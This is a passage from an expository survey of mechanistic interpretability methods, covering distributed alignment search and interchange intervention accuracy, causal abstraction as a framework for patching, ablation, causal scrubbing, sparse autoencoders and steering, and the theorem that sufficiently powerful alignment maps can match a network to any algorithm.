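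Now suppose we first undo the 20-degree rotation. The coordinates are then the inputs themselves, (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. We replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1), and rotate forward again to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted.

We knew the right rotation in this case because we had the formulas. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from examples:

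1. Choose an algorithm, a location in the network, and the number of dimensions, k, to assign to each variable.
2. Sample a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base with the variable's value taken from the source, and record its answer as the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations at the chosen location.
4. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
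5. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
6. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the target answer becomes more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. After many such steps, measure IIA on pairs that were not part of the training.

If the k chosen directions are the columns of a matrix Q, steps 3 to 5 amount to

h_new = h_base + Q(Qᵀh_source − Qᵀh_base)

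The part of the base's activations outside these k directions stays exactly as it was.

Testing on held-out interventions matters because DAS trains directly on the quantity it reports. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, repeats the training with different values of k, selects the best, and evaluates alignments on held-out interventions. The first DAS experiments reported scores on the training pairs and took the best of three runs, so their results are somewhat optimistic.

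### What the first experiments found

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to solve hierarchical equality perfectly, using random vectors as the objects to compare. Distributed alignment search (DAS) then found an alignment between the pair-by-pair algorithm and the first hidden layer with 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The best alignment with individual neurons reached 73 percent. A search described as brute-force reached only 60 percent because it considered only groups of neighbouring neurons.

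The researchers then tested whether the directions for the first verdict held the verdict itself or the two objects, which the network could compare later. They trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity within these directions. It scored 51 percent at best, about chance, which suggests that the network had computed whether the objects match and discarded their identities.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. The task was again language inference, with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the direction of entailment. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation. DAS again found a perfect match, in BERT's ninth layer, but this time the second rotation could split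 the supposed entailment variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98 percent. BERT was apparently storing the two words and comparing them later. The perfect IIA showed that these directions determined whether one word entailed the other, but not that the network had already computed the entailment.

### Scaling to a large language model

Researchers using DAS originally had to guess k, the number of dimensions for each variable. This was a problem for large models such as Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Its activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and training a separate rotation for every possible k would take far too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. It starts with soft boundaries between the groups of coordinates, so that a swap can mix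 base and source values, and gradually sharpens them until each coordinate is either swapped or left alone.

They gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the price was between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. It answered correctly 85 percent of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly, and used a random rotation as the baseline:

| Algorithm | Variables tested | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
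|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The left-boundary and two-boundary algorithms clearly do better, especially compared with their baselines. Both can be correct descriptions of the network, because we get the left-boundary algorithm if we remove the variable for the upper limit from the two-boundary algorithm and let the output check that limit directly.

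The alignments also held in new conditions. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the range 5.49 to 8.49, then tested it with 2.51 to 5.51, and IIA stayed at about 95 percent. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or changing the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", lowered IIA only slightly. When they ran Boundless DAS on a model with random weights, IIA reached at most 69 percent on the original task, about what always giving the most common answer would achieve, and fell to zero in the new conditions. Transfer is better evidence than the original score, because a rotation that only fits accidents of the training pairs should fail in new conditions.

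Wu and colleagues also point out that a failed search doesn't show that the network lacks the algorithm. The network may represent a variable in a strongly non-linear way, which a rotation would miss, and researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

### How Llama adds months

More recent work uses DAS as one step in a longer investigation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Language models arrange the months in a circle in their activation space, so Llama might find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

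They trained DAS separately for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Each layer of Llama has an attention step, which moves information between words, followed by a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer almost every time. Just after it, the accuracy of those swaps fell by about 80 points, while swapping the answer began to work. That MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The pattern was very similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

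DAS had located the computation but could not distinguish the two algorithms, since both have a starting month, a number of months to add and an answer. Interventions between different tasks could distinguish them, because if Llama adds, "six months after August" should produce the same intermediate result as "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month questions into addition prompts. Llama then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers, which movement around a circle of twelve would not explain.

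Copying in the other direction, from addition to the three calendar tasks, gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed one time in seven for weekdays and less often for the other two tasks. On questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", Llama had still computed the right total in 63 percent of interventions, so the mistake often came from converting the total into a month.

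The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that MLP. These neurons form clusters that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. The researchers could steer Llama's answers with these cyclic features, but only by making them ten times their normal size. So the features are involved in the computation but may not account for all of it.

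### Cheaper searches and simpler hypotheses

DAS requires a training run for each candidate location, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) narrow down the locations first. For each variable in the algorithm, they record an "effect signature", which is how the output changes when they swap that variable across many pairs of inputs. They do the same for each location in the network. In the equality network, for instance, swapping h₁ and h₂ changes the answer for exactly the pairs where swapping B₁ does.

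PLOT then matches the two sets of signatures using optimal transport, which pairs up two collections with the smallest total mismatch. It can start with whole layers or word positions and then search for smaller groups of coordinates within the best ones. When Chang and colleagues used PLOT to choose where to run DAS, they got about the same accuracy as a full search, but 3.6 times faster for a small network that adds binary numbers and about 20 times faster for Google's Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions.

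PLOT can also produce interventions without DAS, and on the multiple-choice task these came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS's accuracy. They combine several locations with different weights and an adjustable overall strength, so they may move an activation only part of the way to its value on the source input, or past it. A good score shows that such an intervention controls the output as predicted, but it is weaker evidence that the network stores the variable at those locations.

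In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe that IIA depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after an intervention, not on its internal steps. With their method, the researcher therefore only has to specify the possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce, not how the network finds the answer. Suppose the base is a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, where C is correct, and the source is a question whose fourth option is correct. If we replace the position of the correct option in the base with the position from the source, the answer to the base question should change from C to A.

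The method takes its targets from the network's own answers, so it can learn from questions that the network gets wrong. This is an advantage if we want to know what the network represents, whether or not it is true. On science questions where the source answer was wrong, swaps carried that answer over in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent when the training used correct answers. However, the result supports a weaker claim, because the method identifies directions that carry a variable without comparing the network with a complete algorithm. The method also saves little work for some variables, such as the carry in an addition, where listing the possible answers requires solving the addition.

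### Comparing the methods

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for locating variables by their IIA on shared tasks. DAS was consistently the best, and DBM, a simpler method that learns which existing coordinates to swap, also did well. DBM generally did no better with features from principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders, which both find features without reference to an algorithm. *MIB* notes that the ranking is unsurprising, because only DAS learned its features with help from the algorithm.

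Muratore and Mathis report the following scores, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of the answer, Gemma-2-2B | Position of the answer, Llama-3.1-8B | Carry in addition, Gemma-2-2B | Carry in addition, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| DBM | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| DBM with sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
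| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Programmable Semantic Interventions | 76 (92) | 80 (91) | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |

The methods can find the position of the correct option quite reliably. The carry is much harder to find, especially in Gemma, where DAS barely beats random directions. Either these models don't have a carry variable, or the methods can't find it. We can't tell which from the benchmark, because nobody knows what algorithm the models use.

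The new method's small leads over DAS also come partly from more data and longer training. Muratore and Mathis found that the two methods performed about the same when the amount of data and length of training were equal.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods with non-linear components in a later competition based on the benchmark. A higher IIA is harder to interpret with these methods, because more flexible maps can match more algorithms. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason.

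### How many interventions are enough?

All these scores are estimates from samples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the IIA as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and works out how far the measured score could be from it. For a number of tests n that the researcher fixes in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

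√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the acceptable probability of being wrong. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points either way. To get it down to one point, we would need more than 18,000 tests.

This calculation assumes that the researcher runs all the tests and looks at the result once, but interpretability research rarely works like that. Researchers often do one or more of the following:

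- They check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Random fluctuations give a mediocre alignment many chances to cross the threshold.
- They try many layers, positions and algorithms and report the best score, which is likely to have benefited from luck.
- They look for failures and then test more cases like them, so the average no longer describes the original distribution.

For the first problem, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which give a range after every test. There is at least a 95 percent chance that all of these ranges contain the true value, so a researcher can stop testing at any point. The simplest version widens the margin after 1,000 tests from 4.3 points to 9.5. A more efficient version can be described as a gambler betting against each candidate value for the true score. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying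 the stake by 20, so we can reject any candidate for which the gambler does so. This works especially well when nearly all the tests give the same result. In Asiaee's experiments, it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

To correct for choosing the best of many candidates, a researcher can divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 1,000 tests each, the fixed-sample margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 percentage points. To correct for a deliberate search for failures, the researcher gives less weight to the kinds of test they have oversampled.

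The differences between leading methods can be smaller than these margins of error. Muratore and Mathis say that one test pair changes the score by 0.8 points at one multiple-choice site in Gemma, which implies about 125 pairs. With that many pairs, a score of 92 percent has a usual margin of about 5 points either way. The one-point difference in the table between DAS and the newer method at their best layers could therefore easily be due to chance.

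Asiaee also shows how much a score can depend on the choice of interventions. He took a network that recognises handwritten digits and made a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. In both networks, he swapped some of these units between pairs of images. The two networks agreed 99 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and 69 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. Both figures are correct for their own distribution of interventions. More samples would make either figure more precise, but a researcher would still have to work out which distribution to use and whether the score measures the mechanism they care about.

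## Which interpretability methods does causal abstraction cover?

Distributed alignment search grew out of the theory of causal abstraction, but most interpretability methods did not. Researchers also switch off parts of a network, look for features without any algorithm in mind, and push activations in a chosen direction to change the network's behaviour. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025 journal version), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that a wide range of these methods are special cases of causal abstraction. They say that most of the methods assume a high-level model with only two or three variables, and that a positive result means this model is an exact or approximate transformation of the network.

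| Methods | Implied high-level model | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Input → output | A simple model gives the same answers as the network |
| Activation patching, causal mediation | Input → component → output | The input's effect passes through the component |
| Ablation, concept erasure, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing | Input → output ← switch | A behaviour breaks, or survives, when researchers disable certain parts |
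| Sparse autoencoders, DAS | New variables for the network itself | The activations split into features that researchers can set separately |
| Steering | An intervention on such a feature | Changing the feature changes the behaviour as predicted |

### Inputs and outputs

LIME is a popular method that explains a classifier's decision by fitting a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the classifier's outputs on small variations of the input. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's measure of fidelity is an approximate-transformation score in which the only interventions are choices of nearby inputs. The score does not depend on the simple model's internal structure, so for the equality network, the pair-by-pair algorithm and the algorithm that counts ones would both score perfectly.

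Other behavioural methods start from real-world concepts. CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, tests estimates of how a diner's experience of the food, service, noise and ambiance affects the star rating that a classifier predicts. If we marginalize everything except food quality and the predicted rating, we get another two-variable model. It captures a causal effect, but not how the classifier gets from the review to the rating.

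Integrated gradients fits causal abstraction less naturally. This method gives each unit a share of the credit for an output by adding up gradients as the activations move from a baseline to their actual values. The shares sum to the difference between the output at the baseline and the actual output. If the baseline consists of activations from a source input, we can use the shares to work out the result of an interchange intervention. But the usual baseline is zero, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that using integrated gradients to compute an interchange intervention would be inefficient.

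### Patching and mediation

Researchers use the term "activation patching" for interchange interventions, but some also use it for switching components off or transforming activations arbitrarily. Geiger and colleagues suggest using "activation patching" for any intervention on hidden activations, and "interchange intervention" only for replacing activations with those from another input.

Causal mediation analysis uses such swaps to split the effect of a change in the input into a part that passes through a component and a part that bypasses it. Suppose we change the equality network's input from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 0). The output is 0.01 both times, so the total effect is zero. We get the indirect effect through h₁ and h₂ by keeping the old input but giving these two units the values they take on the new one. The output falls to 0, an effect of −0.01. We get the direct effect by using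 the new input but holding h₁ and h₂ at their old values, and the output again falls by 0.01. The change of input flips both verdicts, and the two flips cancel out. A behavioural test would therefore find no effect, but mediation analysis shows that h₁ and h₂ matter.

A component is a complete mediator if the indirect effect equals the total effect for every change of input. Geiger and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the network can be abstracted to a three-variable chain with no direct arrow from input to output. The entire first hidden layer of the equality network satisfies this condition, as does any entire hidden layer in a network where information passes strictly from one layer to the next. The chain's middle variable takes the raw activations as its values, so complete mediation shows where the information passes but not what it represents.

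Path patching does the same for connections. With the base (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), replacing h₁ and h₂ with their source values raises the output from 0 to 0.01. If only k₁ and k₂ receive the source values, the output rises to 1, and if only k₃ and k₄ receive them, it stays at 0. The path through k₁ and k₂ therefore changes the answer, while the path through k₃ and k₄ nearly cancels that change when both paths carry the source values.

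### Switching parts off

In an ablation, researchers replace a component's activations with zeros, averages, noisy values or values from a random input. Geiger and colleagues describe this with a collider, a model in which two variables, here the input and a switch, both affect a third, the output. The high-level model produces the same output as the network when the switch is off, and the degraded behaviour that the researcher expects when it is on. In concept erasure, someone who removes the concept "dog" from an image captioner expects it to get dogs wrong and everything else right.

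The collider has a switch but no variable for the concept's values. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can test whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

The researcher also has to specify the degraded behaviour in advance. If we set h₁ and h₂ to zero in the equality network, it answers as if the first pair always matched. If we instead set each to its average over the sixteen inputs, 0.25, it answers as if the first pair always differed. Accuracy falls to 50 percent in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two ablations, even though they give opposite answers on every input. If we define the degraded behaviour as whatever the ablated network does, the outputs match automatically, so comparing them doesn't test anything.

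Circuit analysis uses ablation for the opposite purpose, to test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers cut every connection outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, associates ablation with testing whether a component is necessary and interchange interventions with testing whether it is sufficient, but circuit analysis doesn't fit this division. The collider shows the difference, because the expected output when the switch is on is the original behaviour instead of a degraded one.

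But this model captures only part of what people mean by a circuit. The whole network would count as a circuit of itself, since there would be no connections to cut. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which examines six circuits from the literature, therefore has separate criteria for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether the circuit is minimal.

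### When two tests disagree

Causal scrubbing starts from a more detailed hypothesis about the network. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, this hypothesis determines which activations we can replace without affecting the network's behaviour. If a component doesn't matter under the hypothesis, we replace its activation with the one it has on a random input. If the component represents some variable under the hypothesis, we choose a random input that gives this variable the same value. The hypothesis passes if the network still behaves as before.

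In the equality network, h₁ and h₂ contain no information about the second pair of inputs. A hypothesis can get this wrong and still describe an algorithm that always gives the right answer. For example, it could claim that h₁ and h₂ together store a complete copy of all four inputs, that h₃ and h₄ store another, and that the network reads the second pair from h₁ and h₂, reads the first pair from h₃ and h₄, and compares them.

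If we treat the second hidden layer and the output as one step, this hypothesis passes causal scrubbing perfectly. Any replacement for h₁ and h₂ must come from an input with the same complete copy, and only the original input has that copy, so scrubbing doesn't change the network's behaviour.

The hypothesis fails under interchange interventions. Suppose we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source (1, 0, 0, 0) into the base (0, 0, 0, 0). The algorithm then compares the source's second pair with the base's first pair. The two values in each pair are equal, so the algorithm predicts "true", but the network outputs "false". Across all 256 combinations of base and source, the algorithm and the network agree 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

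Geiger and colleagues' analysis shows that the tests concern different high-level models, so their results do not conflict. Causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. The high-level model that scrubbing tests is another collider, whose switch records whether the researcher has scrubbed the network. Here, scrubbing preserves the behaviour even though the network does not run the proposed algorithm. Only the interchange interventions test whether the network runs that algorithm.

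Causal scrubbing is more informative when a hypothesis allows many replacements. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. It accurately identified the correct hypotheses and measured how wrong the others were, though the researchers also reported limitations.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

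A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An encoder computes the features, and a decoder turns them back into activations. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a change of variables, like the rotation in DAS. Researchers still have to work out which features, if any, correspond to an algorithm's variables.

Unlike a rotation, a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Geiger and colleagues say that one with zero reconstruction error would count as a bijective translation, and that real ones are approximate transformations. But they do not specify which similarity measure or set of interventions to use, or how good the approximation has to be. This matters because even a small reconstruction error may be too large if the network relies heavily on the missing part.

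Even with perfect reconstruction, we can't assume that the features are separate variables, as the definition of modular features requires. For example, a single neuron with activation a could have the features f₁ = ReLU(a) and f₂ = ReLU(−a). The decoder computes f₁ − f₂, which always recovers a exactly. When a is 3, the features are (3, 0). If we set f₂ to 2, the decoder gives 3 − 2 = 1, and encoding this again gives (1, 0), so f₂ returns to 0 and f₁ changes even though we didn't change it directly. More generally, when there are more features than neurons, the encoder never produces many of the possible combinations of feature values.

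*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives another reason for doubt. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a sparse autoencoder with too many features could learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, instead of six. The essay also points out that some variables, such as a counter in a loop, make sense only through their role in a program. We would learn little about such a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Both points support testing features by intervention, as causal abstraction requires, before treating them as a network's variables.

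In activation steering, researchers change activations directly, often by adding a fixed vector, to make a model behave differently. We can describe this as an intervention on a high-level variable if we define ω for steering instead of for swaps. But success in steering doesn't mean that the network normally uses the variable. Suppose we add a unit k₅ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2) to the equality network and add 2k₅ to the value before the final ReLU. This unit is zero on all sixteen inputs, so interchange interventions on it have no effect. Yet if we force it to 1, the network answers "false" to everything. Geiger and colleagues accept that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning but not how the network reasons.

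### Does the framework constrain these methods?

The 2023 version of the paper, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, lists five kinds of method as special cases of causal abstraction, including LIME, causal mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations. The later version adds others, including causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering. The framework may cover so many methods because it is very general, or simply because its conditions are easy to satisfy.

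Causal mediation analysis is another candidate for the common basis of interpretability. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) proposes it because most studies use ad hoc evaluations and often do not define their basic causal units. Asiaee likewise describes activation patching, path patching and causal tracing (which adds noise to activations) as building on the logic of mediation. Geiger and colleagues would regard this as agreement, since they count mediation analysis as a special case of causal abstraction, but the same experiments can evidently be described in either framework.

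Geiger and colleagues make the framework permissive because they don't want to fix the units of analysis in advance. They see the claim that a particular set of features is useful as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, but argues that the field also needs other theories. It also objects that, under causal abstraction, one model either is or is not an abstraction of another, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. Approximate transformation partly answers that objection.

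*Position* (2026), which audits published interpretability papers, argues that each method depends on assumptions that researchers should state. Describing a method as a causal abstraction does not verify these assumptions. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. Sparse autoencoders assume that they learn the network's own features, not an arbitrary rotation of those features.

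*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies a similar gap when researchers find an effect on the prompts they tested and imply that the mechanism works the same way elsewhere. It also discusses a pragmatic alternative from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks instead of by internal measures. This avoids some arguments about what the true variables are. But as the steered unit k₅ shows, a method can control a network without correctly describing how it works.

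Causal abstraction puts few limits on which methods researchers can use, but it restricts what they can conclude from the results. They can't infer that a network computes a variable just because an ablation hurts performance, since this can also happen when the network has no such variable, as in the collider. The framework can also help researchers improve a hypothesis if the high-level model has internal structure. In a toy logic task, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the framework to refine the proposed algorithm repeatedly, instead of only scoring a finished one.

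These limits are weaker if researchers can choose any change of variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls causal abstraction "vacuous" without prior constraints on the alignment map.

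## Can every network be matched to every algorithm?

The result of an interchange intervention depends on the alignment map, the invertible function that determines which parts of the activations correspond to which variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, NeurIPS 2025) proves that this definition is too permissive, because if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it.

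### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about "input-restricted distributed abstraction", which is roughly what DAS tests for. "Distributed" means that an alignment map re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates and gives each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates. "Input-restricted" means that the network and the algorithm have to agree only when we set variables to values that some input produces, possibly after earlier swaps. Any algorithm is an abstraction of any network in this sense if:

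1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
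5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Text and digital images are countable, and modern networks are more than large enough for the algorithms researchers propose. It is less obvious that a language model can produce every output, because it scores a very large vocabulary using a much shorter vector, which could make some words impossible to predict. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

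The assumption that layers keep all the information is more demanding, because a ReLU can erase the difference between two inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep their inputs distinct. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but when they ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, and repeated this ten times, no two inputs produced the same activations.

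The hand-built equality network does not satisfy this assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its hidden activations are identical on (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), even though the first and third inputs match only in the former. Suppose we copy the result of that comparison from each of these sources into the base (0, 0, 0, 0). The algorithm that compares the first input with the third predicts "true" for the first swap and "false" for the second, but the network gives the same output both times, whatever alignment map we use. We can therefore rule out an algorithm like this when the network discards information the algorithm needs, but not when the network preserves all the information in its input.

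### How the proof works

Suppose another network solves the same task but keeps all sixteen four-bit inputs distinct in a hidden layer with two neurons. We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them in binary, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (1, 0, 1, 0) is 10. We want to match this network to the algorithm that compares the first bit with the third, swapping only the result of that comparison.

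First, we choose an alignment map that writes the input's number in both new coordinates, so input 13 becomes (13, 13). We assign the first coordinate to the verdict, which works because the input's number determines whether its first and third values match. The second coordinate is spare.

Take input 13 as the base and input 10 as the source. After the swap, the coordinates are (10, 13). No input produces this combination, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm takes the verdict "match" from the source. In the base, the second and fourth values also match, so the algorithm's answer is "true". We let (10, 13) stand for some unused setting of the activations that makes the network output "true". Without the swap, the network outputs "false" on input 13, so the swap changes the network's answer to the one the algorithm gives.

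There are 256 possible combinations of two numbers. Sixteen arise without a swap, and we can deal with the other 240 in the same way. The alignment map has to be invertible, so each combination needs its own setting. There are enough settings even for infinitely many inputs, because a network's output changes continuously with its activations, and any setting that clearly produces "true" is therefore surrounded by infinitely many others that do too.

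The general proof does this one layer at a time. The spare coordinate in each layer stores the input and any earlier swaps, so the map always has enough information to determine the algorithm's output.

In this construction, the alignment map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct, give the right answers when nobody intervenes, and be able to produce each output. To match the network to a different algorithm, we would only need to fill in the table differently. In the circuit with variables D₁ and D₂, the translation performed part of the algorithm's computation, but here it works out every answer that a swap should produce.

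### Matching networks that have learned nothing

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps from examples, using a RevNet, a neural network that is invertible by design. They could make the map more powerful by giving the RevNet more or wider layers.

The first experiments repeated the original DAS tests on hierarchical equality, using a network with three hidden layers of sixteen units that solved the task almost perfectly after training. With rotations as the alignment maps, the pair-by-pair algorithm had a much lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to 100 percent in all three layers. The differences in IIA under rotations seem to show where the network represents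 whether each pair is equal, but they disappear when the map is powerful enough to find this information in every layer.

They also tried this with networks at earlier stages of training. Before training, when the weights were still random, the most powerful map they tested reached an IIA of over 80 percent in the first hidden layer. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

The results were even more striking for language models tested on indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to complete text such as "Ann and Tom found a key. Tom gave it to" with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. If we replace its value with the one from "Sue and Max found a coin. Sue gave it to", the answer to the first example should change to "Tom".

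Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four Pythia language models, with 31 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, yet with random weights the alignment was perfect at all four sizes. After training, it was somewhat worse for the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that late in training, these models' activations may concentrate in a few directions, which would make the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

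The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The assumption is necessary because, without a swap, the alignment map and its inverse cancel out, so the network gives its own answer. If this answer is wrong, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network. But IIA will not detect this if every test includes a swap, as in the equality experiments, because the map can then correct the answer. The RevNet itself has in effect learned the task and uses the network to produce the output.

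We could catch these cases by first checking whether the network solves the task without interventions. This check would not help with a trained network that does solve the task, which is the case the theorem is about and the one researchers usually care about.

### Where the powerful maps failed

The RevNets did not succeed with every algorithm. One algorithm for hierarchical equality stores the first object and does all the comparisons later. Its IIA stayed at about 50 percent with every type of map, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

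To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured the RevNet's IIA on the examples it had trained on. It was no higher than 55 percent with the usual 1.28 million training examples, but over 99 percent with only 1,000. So a RevNet of this size could memorise 1,000 examples but not 1.28 million.

The network's activations suggest why this variable was so hard to recover. The researchers measured the smallest distance between pairs of inputs, and between the activations these inputs produce, in a large random sample. They compared pairs of inputs that have the same two verdicts with pairs that don't:

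| Where | Smallest distance, same verdicts | Smallest distance, different verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | about 2 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | about 19 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | about 27 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | about 45 |

The network pushes inputs with the same verdicts together until they are almost indistinguishable. Technically, it still has information about the individual objects, so the theorem's assumption appears to hold, but a map would need extreme precision to use that information. This fits the original DAS experiments, which found that a similar network had computed whether the objects match and discarded their identities. The RevNet's failure therefore reflects a property of the network that the theorem doesn't account for, because it allows unlimited precision.

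In discussing the theorem, Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find the required maps and say that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object but misleading about the experiments as a whole, since the RevNets did very well on the pair-by-pair algorithm and on indirect objects.

The learned maps also failed to generalize to new names, with low IIA on sentences whose names were not in the training data.

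### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made famous arguments, now known as triviality arguments, against simple accounts of what it takes to implement a computation. On one such account, a physical system runs a program whenever we can label its states so that they follow the program's steps. By this standard, a rock warming in the sun plays chess, because it goes through a long series of different states, and we could label the first as the first step of a chess program, the second as the second step, and so on.

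David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, with the same causal relations between them as in the program. The labels on the rock don't meet this condition, because they describe only a single sequence of events, not what would have happened if one part had been different. Many people expected causal requirements like these to solve the problem.

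Sutter and colleagues do not discuss this literature, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument. Its matches assign separate coordinates to each variable and remain correct under interventions, so they meet the sort of requirements that were meant to exclude the rock.

The theorem claims less than the older arguments in one respect. It applies only to systems that solve the task, so it doesn't apply to rocks. We can still say objectively which function a network computes. But the choice of which algorithm we say it uses becomes arbitrary, and interpretability researchers want to find out which algorithm it uses.

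The problem also affects claims about what networks represent. Many philosophers think an internal state gets its meaning at least partly from its causal role. If every network that solves hierarchical equality implements every algorithm for it, then each network represents whether the first two objects match, whether the first and third match, and anything else in some correct algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues still lean towards accepting the permissive definition. A perfect match gives them what they want from a causal explanation, including the ability to change any one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the others alone. They compare the theorem to results showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have some corresponding internal structure. People usually welcome those results. So they would say that the network does implement all these algorithms, but that most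 of these facts explain little.

The control over the network is real, but in the proof's construction it comes from the map. Someone with a table of the algorithm's answers could control the network just as well by overwriting its output.

### Allowing only rotations

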